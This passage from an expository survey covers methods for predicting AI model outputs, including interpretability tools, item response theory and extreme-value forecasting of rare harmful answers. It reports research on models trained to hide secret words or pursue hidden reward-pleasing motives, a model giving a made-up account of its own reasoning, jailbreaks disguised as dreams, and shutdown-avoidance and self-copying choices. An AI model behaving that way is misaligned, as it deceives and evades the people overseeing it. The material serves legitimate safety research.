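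The calculation also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for inputs drawn from a bell curve but not for the questions people ask a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) proposes learning the distribution of inputs from real examples and then calculating what the network does with it. This would still use sampling for the outside world, which is safe, according to the article, because nobody has optimised the world to look good on tests.

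### The conjecture about matching sampling

ARC's researchers believe that these obstacles can be overcome. *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that every architecture has an estimator that can predict a network's average output from its weights and an explanation of its structure. Using about as much computation as N runs of the network, the estimator should have an average squared error no larger than that of N random samples. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights and may be incomprehensible to people, so the principle does not imply that a short or readable description would be enough.

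The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not defined formally. Mainly, this means it must never assume that unseen cases resemble the ones it has checked. Suppose a network takes n bits as input and a simple calculation suggests an average output of 0. The estimator then tries 100 inputs, and the network outputs 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would report only 100/2ⁿ, because it keeps the estimate of 0 for the inputs it has not checked. If the network does output 1 for every input, the explanation should show why.

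Such an estimator can be much more accurate than sampling if it uses the network's structure. For example, if a network takes 100 bits but only the first ten affect its output, the estimator can use this to find the exact average by checking all 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. Sampling 1,024 random inputs instead would give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points if the output is 0 or 1 about equally often.

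An explanation could satisfy a simple version of the principle by stating the average. ARC therefore requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, so that one stored answer is not enough. Another version requires that the explanation can be found by an algorithm that builds it as the weights change during training, using at most about as much computation as the training itself.

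The training history is worth including because the weights alone may not reveal a network's structure. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, reading them would be no more useful than running the network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes recording structure as training creates it, before it can be hidden.

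Wu and colleagues conjecture more broadly that a mechanistic calculation can match or exceed any estimation procedure, given the training history or the process that selected the weights. They call the conjecture bold and illustrate it with chess. The usual way to find out how often one chess network beats another is to have them play, and after 10,000 games the standard error of the win rate is at most half a percentage point. The conjecture implies that reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategies could give an estimate at least as good with no more computation, though nobody has shown how to do this.

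The results on random networks support the conjecture only weakly, because those networks have no learned structure to explain. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case in which structure has to be identified and given to an estimator. The conjecture also cannot be fully proved or refuted until "mechanistic" is defined precisely.

### Proofs instead of estimates

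A mechanistic estimate can be wrong if one of its assumptions fails. A proof instead guarantees a lower bound on a network's accuracy, but the proof may be very long or the bound very weak. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding how a network works makes such proofs shorter.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head attended more to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and then copied the numbers it attended to. The order of the four numbers hardly mattered.

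The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. Shorter proofs use facts about the mechanism to cover many inputs at once. For example, the researchers proved that a network must be correct on an input if it is correct on certain related inputs with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of a number. For all numbers well below the largest, they assume the worst-case value.

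| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group together the much smaller numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a better method for adding worst cases | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show how much understanding the network can improve the bound with a proof of about the same length. The short proofs add up separate worst cases for each part of the network, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes 5y and another −5y, where y is 0 or 1. The total is always 0, but the separate worst cases are 0 and −5, which add up to −5. The researchers doubled the bound by identifying parts that depend mainly on the same variable and combining them before looking for the worst case.

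The bound also depends on how well the account fits the particular network. Some proofs replace the head's attention scores with a single simple pattern. Networks whose scores were closer to that pattern tended to have higher guaranteed accuracy, even when the proofs were the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any account of a network's mechanism. A program takes the weights and the account and returns a guaranteed bound. An account scores well if the bound is high and the proof is short.

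Sampling is still better here for forecasting average accuracy. Ten thousand random inputs would measure it with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, while the 34-million-operation proof guarantees only that it is at least 95.3%. The proof's advantage is certainty, which matters more when a single failure would be unacceptable. But these networks were small enough to check on every input, and they lacked the ReLU-style layers that most language models have.

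The main obstacle to longer calculations is that small unexplained errors accumulate. A simplified account leaves something out at each step. Suppose it omits 10,000 terms, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 1 or −1. A proof that doesn't establish how the signs are arranged has to allow for a total as large as 100. If the correct answer's score is 5 higher than any other, the omitted terms almost certainly don't change the answer, but the proof cannot rule it out.

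Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each of the weight tables behind the attention scores separately. The actual combined error was small, but the worst-case bound was orders of magnitude larger, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel in a network, and they suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst one. Cumulant propagation takes this approach on random networks, where it gives accurate averages but no guarantee for any particular network.

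## Features, circuits and programs as predictors of outputs

Researchers can test a concept-level description of a network by running it in place of the network and counting how often the outputs agree. The Python translations of the Breakout networks matched them in every game state, but language models had written those networks. Descriptions of trained language models reproduce much less of their behaviour, partly because such a model may contain no short program. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds two-digit numbers, and found several rough methods working in parallel rather than a single procedure with carrying. For 36 + 59, some parts of the model make answers of about the right size more likely, and others make answers that end in 5 more likely.

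### Features and transcoders

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model has more concepts to represent than it has units. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each stand for one thing. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of such directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them:

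a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here a is the list of activations at one point in the model, each d is a feature's direction from the dictionary, and each f is how active that feature is. A penalty keeps most of the f's at zero. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, so the directions need not mean anything to a person.

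A transcoder imitates a step of the network's computation, while a sparse autoencoder only redescribes activations. The transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, using few active features, as the autoencoder does. An MLP block is the part of each layer that works like the hidden units of Network A. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

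### The replacement model

The team built a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's prediction for every MLP output in the original model and leaving the attention heads unchanged. For a small language model with 18 layers, the largest transcoder had ten million features, of which about 88 were active on each token.

The replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The team used only prompts on which the original was right but gave its answer a probability below 80%. Excluding confident predictions probably made the test harder, though excluding mistakes may have made it easier. If every token in a text were this difficult and the matches were independent, ten tokens in a row would match about once in a thousand attempts.

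The replacement model is also a long description of the original. If the original model's vectors have 1,000 components, ten million features need at least 20 billion numbers to read from and write to them, whereas the layers of a standard 18-layer transformer of that width have about 0.2 billion weights. The advantage of the features is that so few are active at once.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues built a local replacement model that matches the original model exactly on that prompt. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded the difference between each transcoder prediction and the true MLP output. They then added this difference back as an error term and fixed the attention patterns at their recorded values. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* draws the same distinction between a full replacement model and a local one that preserves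 the original outputs.

The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features are right. If the true value is 7, the error term is 2 when the transcoder predicts 5 and 7 when it predicts 0, so the total is 7 either way. The error terms also come from a forward pass of the original model, so a local replacement model cannot predict the output for a prompt until the original model has run on it.

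### What the error terms hide

The team drew attribution graphs from the local replacement model to show how tokens, features and error terms contribute to the next token. An error term has no inputs in the graph, so causes can't be traced back beyond it. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the other 39% from error terms.

People can read these graphs only after heavy pruning, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the inputs to its important nodes, and a version with 55 nodes accounted for 70%.

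Fixing the attention patterns leaves other causes out of the graph. In one example, the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, correctly choosing option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks tokens after "(b)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happens in the attention heads.

### Familiar inputs and new ones

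Error terms can dominate on unusual prompts, including the kind that someone forecasting misuse would care about. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters and capitals in a request for password-stealing software. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the team could not trace how it had recognised the request.

A simplification can match a network's outputs exactly on familiar inputs but be wrong on others. For example, removing the ReLUs from Network B's second and third hidden units does not change the output for non-negative inputs but can change it for negative ones.

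In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues reported the same pattern in small transformers they had trained on artificial bracket languages and on computer code. They simplified the transformers' internal representations by clustering them or reducing their dimensions. The simplified versions tended to match the originals better on familiar kinds of input than on new ones.

Later work on transcoders has not removed this risk. Ameisen and colleagues trained theirs on varied text to match the output of every layer, which should help, but they acknowledge that even a perfect match on the training texts would not guarantee a match elsewhere. The cross-layer design can also misrepresent the steps a model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder trained separately for each layer shows a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version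 collapses into features in the first layer. The result is easier to read, but if the original model works in steps, the description has the wrong structure and could give wrong predictions about what happens when an engineer interrupts one of them.

### Scoring the description of a feature

Predicting outputs from features also requires knowing what each feature stands for. In the usual procedure, a program collects passages in which a feature is very active, and a language model describes what they have in common. A second language model, the simulator, then uses only this description to predict how active the feature will be on each token of new passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) scores its concepts with this procedure, which builds on a method that OpenAI researchers introduced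 in 2023.

A description can score well by capturing something that often occurs with the feature's real trigger. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled addition features from example texts, they thought one responded to sums ending in 5, but it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Both descriptions predict activity on 36 + 59, but the first also wrongly predicts it on 7 + 8.

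A correct description of when a feature is active does not specify how the feature affects the output. The description "how far x1 exceeds x2" perfectly predicts the activity of Network A's first hidden unit. If an engineer changes that unit's outgoing weight from 1 to −5, the description remains just as accurate, but the output on (5, 2) drops from 3 to −15.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *Circuit Insights*. One feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, is active on the word "on" and on certain verbs. It mainly makes the model continue with phrases such as "the basis of" or "based on". Nobody could tell this from the list of words that activate the feature.

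### Descriptions from weights

Golimblevskaia and colleagues also tried to describe transcoder features from their weights. Their method, WeightLens, multiplies a feature's input weights by the vector of every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens with exceptionally high results. It adds tokens from the descriptions of earlier features that feed strongly into this one. It then runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that activate the feature, so it does not rely on weights alone.

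The team compared weight-based descriptions with activation-based ones for about 250 features per layer. The weight-based descriptions did at least as well on clarity, which measures whether a language model can use a description to write texts that activate the feature. The activation-based descriptions did better on purity, which measures whether the feature does not activate on unrelated texts.

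WeightLens found validated descriptions for 59% of features in GPT-2 Small, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the other features depend on context, which a list of single tokens cannot capture, and activation-based descriptions of them were poor too. A companion method, CircuitLens, looks for the earlier tokens that influence a feature through attention. One feature seemed to be active on unrelated words, but CircuitLens showed that they all referred back to something already mentioned in the text.

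Under every method, the descriptions scored low on faithfulness, which measures whether a feature pushes the model's output in the direction its description implies. The researchers attribute this mostly to redundancy, since other parts of the model can compensate for a change to a single feature. Faithfulness matters most for forecasting outputs, but better wording of the descriptions can do little to raise it if a feature has little effect on its own.

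### Asking questions about activations

Researchers can train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations instead of labelling features one by one. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models of this kind, called oracles, for four models. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. The researchers put a few placeholder tokens before a question and add the recorded activations at those positions. About a million training examples covered the instructions a model had received, simple properties of a text, and the words just before or after those whose activations were recorded.

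The hardest tests used models that concealed information. Twenty models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. Given activations from prompts that did not mention the word, the oracle identified it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. On another task, the target model followed instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier methods. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle also matched or beat the best methods that only query the model.

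When a model isn't concealing the answer, asking it directly can work much better than asking an oracle that reads its activations. Karvonen and colleagues taught three models facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. Given activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, the oracles answered open questions about these facts with about 14% accuracy, while the models got over 80% right when asked directly. The oracles also tended to guess when they had little information, because their training had not taught them to express uncertainty.

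An activation oracle can answer correctly by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and answering from that text, without using any information about the model's own processing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate, along with their false and vague answers. A fair test therefore needs a baseline that is given only the text.

### A list of concepts in the middle

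Huang and colleagues' Predictive Concept Decoder answers questions about a model's behaviour using a list of concepts drawn from the model's activations. An encoder takes the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts at each token. A decoder receives only these concepts and the question. The encoder does not receive the question, so its list has to be useful for many different questions. If an answer seems surprising, a person can check which concepts were active.

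In one test, the team used prompts that trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions. They gave the decoder a list of concepts from the prompt but not from the reply, then asked it what the assistant was thinking about. For requests disguised as a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful action in 50% of cases. The other methods, which included asking Llama itself about the conversation with and without its reply, did so in fewer than 30%. For a different disguise, giving the decoder the full activations instead of the concept list more than tripled the success rate, so the list had lost important information.

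Every prompt in this test had already produced a dangerous reply. Always predicting a dangerous reply would have been right every time, so the result provides little information about false alarms. The text-only baseline was also weak, since a disguise that confuses Llama when it answers can confuse it again when it reads the conversation. A stronger model reading the same prompts would have been a better comparison.

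In another test, users asked Llama for a large prime number and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When the team later asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama's replies tended to describe a clever, made-up calculation, whereas the outputs of decoders that received the full activations usually mentioned the shortcut. The decoders' accounts of what Llama had done were more accurate, but this test has a similar limitation, since anyone who read the prompt could have predicted the number.

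### Turning activations into text and back

A natural-language autoencoder describes activations without being asked questions about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a Claude model to describe an activation in a few short paragraphs. A second copy turns the text back into an activation, and the first is rewarded when the result is close to the original. The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 0% for always guessing the average.

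Šekrst and Geld object that this measures whether a text identifies an activation, not whether the text is true, just as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence for the objection. Explanations from an independently developed system identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at classifying the same activations.

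Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their explanations made many false claims about the input, and that further training did not reduce the rate. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable. They also tested whether readers could use the explanations to recover known facts. On one of these tests, accuracy rose only from 83% to 86% during training. They acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably have scored highly on all these tests, so the tests give no reason to prefer the explanations to the input.

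Models that differ only in their further training provide better evidence. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes twelve models, each trained to conceal one of three words (moon, ship or snow). The secret word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of token positions. When three copies of the same base model received identical text, their explanations contained three different words, so nobody could have inferred the words from the text alone.

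Identifying a model's hidden motive does not always improve predictions of its behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that secretly tried to please the model scoring its answers. With an autoencoder, the agent could identify this motive without seeing any training data, but it did not find significantly more of the odd behaviours the motive caused than it did without the autoencoder.

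### Predicting the effect of an edit

A partial description may still help predict the effects of edits, which records of past outputs do not cover. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin". When researchers replaced the "Texas" feature with a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento".

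Researchers have also changed outputs by editing the text from a natural-language autoencoder. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the autoencoder's explanation of the model's activation at the end of that line included the word "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model's ending then matched the edit about half the time, although some endings were odd.

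In a second experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common than a random change to the activations did. This is stronger evidence, because the edited text did not contain the desired answer. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have worked like an extra sentence in the prompt, without revealing anything the model believed. Their objection matters less for forecasting the model's behaviour than for explaining it, because the edit had the predicted effect either way.

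Concepts can also indicate the cause of a mistake. Llama often wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and Huang and colleagues found that date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of such questions. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested predictions across many edits, since individual successes do not show how often such predictions fail. They used their graphs to rank how strongly one feature influences another, then switched off the first feature and recorded the change in the second. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured change was 0.72, where 1 means a perfect ordering. One layer after an edit, the local replacement model and the original changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors grew over more layers, especially in the predicted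 size of the change.

The case studies in the same work were easier tests. The team usually edited several related features together, tried the edit at different layers, and used the layer with the largest effect. They then checked whether the output moved in the expected direction, which is much less demanding than predicting how far it would move after a single edit chosen in advance.

An engineer with access to the model can also edit a feature and run the model to get the exact result. The graph's forecast is most useful before then, when the engineer is choosing which of several million features to edit.

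## Past test results as predictors of new outputs

Anyone who can use a chatbot can test it, even without access to its weights or activations. The simplest summary of the results is an average score. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China that scored 79.8% on an American mathematics competition. Someone who knows only this score has to forecast a 79.8% chance of success on every question, from the easiest to the hardest. A better forecast needs information about the individual question as well as the model.

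### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory, which comes from research on human exams, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) states its simplest version, the Rasch model:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any gap between ability and difficulty into a probability of a correct answer. A model with ability 1 has a 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, 50% on one of difficulty 1, and 12% on one of difficulty 3.

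Other versions multiply the gap between ability and difficulty by the question's discrimination. At a discrimination of 3, models with abilities 1 and −1 have a 95% and 5% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, compared with 73% and 27% in the Rasch model. Answers to such a question are therefore stronger evidence of which model is better.

Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer finds the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. Once the difficulties are known, a new model needs to answer only some of the questions. For example, *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) uses 100 language models to fit its general settings for 100 competition mathematics questions. It then estimates the abilities of 28 other models from their answers to 80 of the questions and forecasts their answers to the remaining 20.

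Human exams have thousands of candidates from which to estimate a question's difficulty, but there may be only tens or hundreds of distinct language models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this makes the estimates much less precise. Even if 20 models each had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their answers would give its difficulty a standard error of about 0.45, enough to turn a 50% forecast into 61%. The paper also uses the probability a model gives to each answer option, which is more informative than whether its chosen answer was right, but some companies do not release these probabilities.

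The scale is also relative. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the gaps unchanged, so researchers must set the zero point by convention, for instance at the average ability. That zero point can then shift when they add stronger models. The ADeLe Team, whose general scales are described below, criticises the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking of models based on item response theory, for this reason.

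Forecasting results on a new question is harder, because the question has no difficulty estimate until some models have answered it. Zhou and colleagues note one exception, the linear logistic test model, which calculates a question's difficulty from its features. Their own method builds on this idea.

### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) first released the work as a preprint under the same title. They rate each question on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or above, before any model answers it. Eleven scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth number is the chance of guessing wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

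GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, followed written instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. To estimate it, the researchers use only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured, and fit a logistic curve to the model's results. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences. It correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would push this average below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. Adding other models to the study would not change the ability either.

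These profiles can explain why a model scores very differently on tests with similar names. A small DeepSeek model with abilities of 4.2 to 4.5 in three kinds of reasoning scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that typically require levels 0 to 2. It scored 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, where the required levels are around 4 or 5.

For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a collection of decision trees that takes a question's 19 numbers and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared the trees with two predictors that read the question's text. One used the average of standard numerical codes for the words, and the other was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained further on the task.

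The scores below are AUROC values, which measure the chance that a question the model got right receives a higher forecast than one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Average word codes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Llama reading the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

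On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than Llama at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their probabilities were more accurate, differing from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 4 for Llama. The ratings were better than Llama at separating right answers from wrong ones only on new material. A predictor that reads text can learn to associate a benchmark's typical wording with success, which may be useless or misleading on another benchmark. For GPT-4o, the word codes scored only 0.40 on new benchmarks, worse than guessing.

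Using the ratings also took little computation. Training the trees for one model took four seconds on a laptop processor, while training Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor. But GPT-4o first had to produce about 290,000 ratings, which the predictors for all 15 models share.

Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This may be a misreading of GPT-4o's AUROC, which was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean 88% of forecasts are right. The baseline for accuracy would be 71%, the share of questions GPT-4o answered correctly.

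The forecasts were less reliable for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the collection has too few questions hard enough for the strongest models. That problem has probably grown, because o1 was the most accurate model they tested and much stronger ones have appeared since.

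None of the three predictors in this comparison read a model's internal states. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods with access to those states did no better than methods without it, but a direct comparison is more informative.

### Asking the model follow-up questions

In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) predict whether a language model's answer is correct. After the model answers a question, they ask it about 50 more, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and record the probability of "yes" each time. A linear formula combines these probabilities with the model's stated confidence and, for multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the options. They fit the formula's multipliers using questions whose correct answers are known.

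Their main rival with internal access was another linear formula, which reads the model's activations at the last token. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3 70B:

| Type of question | Activations | Follow-up answers |
|---|---|---|
| Open factual questions | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Common sense | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.55 | 0.54 |
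| Spotting made-up answers | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recognising hateful messages | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Follow-up answers were much better predictors on the two kinds of open question, but activations were much better on hateful messages and, for the smaller Llama models, also better on common sense. The activation method used a single list of activations, while the follow-up method needed about 50 more queries, though on one collection five to ten follow-up questions were enough for an AUROC of about 0.90.

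The follow-up formula also worked better on new material. When the researchers trained it on questions about passages and tested it on open factual questions, it scored 0.90, while the activation formula scored 0.49. One likely reason is that a formula with about 50 inputs is less likely to fit accidental patterns than one with thousands of activations as inputs.

The follow-up answers gave weaker results for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. On open factual questions they scored 0.68, slightly below the 0.70 from sampling ten answers and checking how often they agreed. On programming problems they scored 0.79, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative.

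The formula needs only a consistent difference between the model's responses after right and wrong answers, so the model does not have to judge itself truthfully. Sam and colleagues found that unrelated sentences could replace the follow-up questions and still provide useful information, although the questions generally worked better. The method cannot help someone decide whether to ask the original question, because the model has to answer it first.

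### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Sometimes a forecaster needs only a network's average accuracy on a new kind of data, such as photographs from another country. Before 2025, researchers studied this mainly with image classifiers. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that a network's accuracy on familiar data often predicts its accuracy on the new kind very well. On a graph of the two accuracies with one point per network, the points lie close to a straight line, even when the networks differ in architecture and training time.

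The researchers offer a possible explanation based on data that follow bell curves. Suppose a linear classifier is right whenever its score is above zero, and its mean score is two standard deviations above zero. It is right 97.7% of the time. If the shift doubles the random variation in every direction, the mean is one standard deviation above zero, and accuracy falls to 84.1%. A weaker classifier that starts at one standard deviation drops to half of one, and its accuracy falls from 84.1% to 69.1%. The distance halves for every classifier, so they all fall on one line once the accuracies are converted into standard deviations. But if the variation grows in only some directions, classifiers that rely on those directions lose more accuracy than the others, and the points no longer fall on one line.

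To draw this line, a forecaster needs the correct answers for some of the shifted data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports a way to estimate the line without them, using how often two networks give the same answer. When networks' accuracies on familiar and shifted data lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of them agree lie on almost the same line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applied the method to foundation models, large networks that people adapt to many tasks.

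Suppose that pairs of networks that agree on 90% of familiar pictures agree on 70% of shifted ones, and pairs that agree on 94% of familiar pictures agree on 78% of shifted ones. Agreement on the shifted pictures then rises two points for every point of agreement on the familiar ones. By the same line, a network with 92% accuracy on familiar pictures should have about 74% accuracy on shifted ones. In practice, researchers convert the percentages into standard deviations before fitting the line.

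Agreement is related to accuracy because independently trained networks tend to make different mistakes. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes the finding that two copies of a network trained with different random seeds agree on about as many familiar test inputs as each gets right. But McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT agreed with each other more often than they were right, perhaps because they shared most of their starting weights.

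The method can fail when networks learn the same shortcut, because they then agree on wrong answers. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that misleading correlations in the training data bend the line into a moon shape, and that the agreement curve lies above the accuracy curve. A forecast based on agreement would then be too optimistic. Miller and colleagues also found weaker relations for some kinds of artificial image damage and for tissue images from different hospitals.

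In the 2022 experiments, agreement rates scattered whenever accuracies did, so a forecaster could notice the problem without knowing any correct answers. The result with misleading correlations shows that this check is not enough on its own. Even a line that fits well describes a broad range of networks, and the copies that matched on ordinary tests but differed on unusual ones show that a single network can be far from it.

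### From thousands of queries to deployment

Average scores give little warning of behaviour that never appeared in the tests. Jones and colleagues get more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts will usually look safe when tried once, but its elicitation probability shows that it is riskier than most.

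They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple rule:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one query in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log p by the same factor.

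Suppose the riskiest query in 100 succeeds once in 10⁶ attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000, which should therefore succeed about once in 60 attempts.

The team tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability for the riskiest query. Across tests that used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of forecasts were that close.

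The average error across these settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. The method still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk, the more dangerous mistake here, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

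Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single forward pass. A real user could get the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted any that contained a key word for the substance. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

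They also forecast how instructions from a company using the model might affect its choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 different sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points on questions where no tested instructions had made the bad choice more likely than not. Developers most need forecasts for these questions. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does in an open-ended task.

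The largest forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the tests, far fewer than a popular chatbot receives. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but they lacked the resources to check. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when earlier ones fail. A secret password that triggers the behaviour would defeat the method even if attackers did not adapt, because a test that did not include the password would take its ten highest scores from ordinary requests.

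## Traits, goals and self-explanations as predictors

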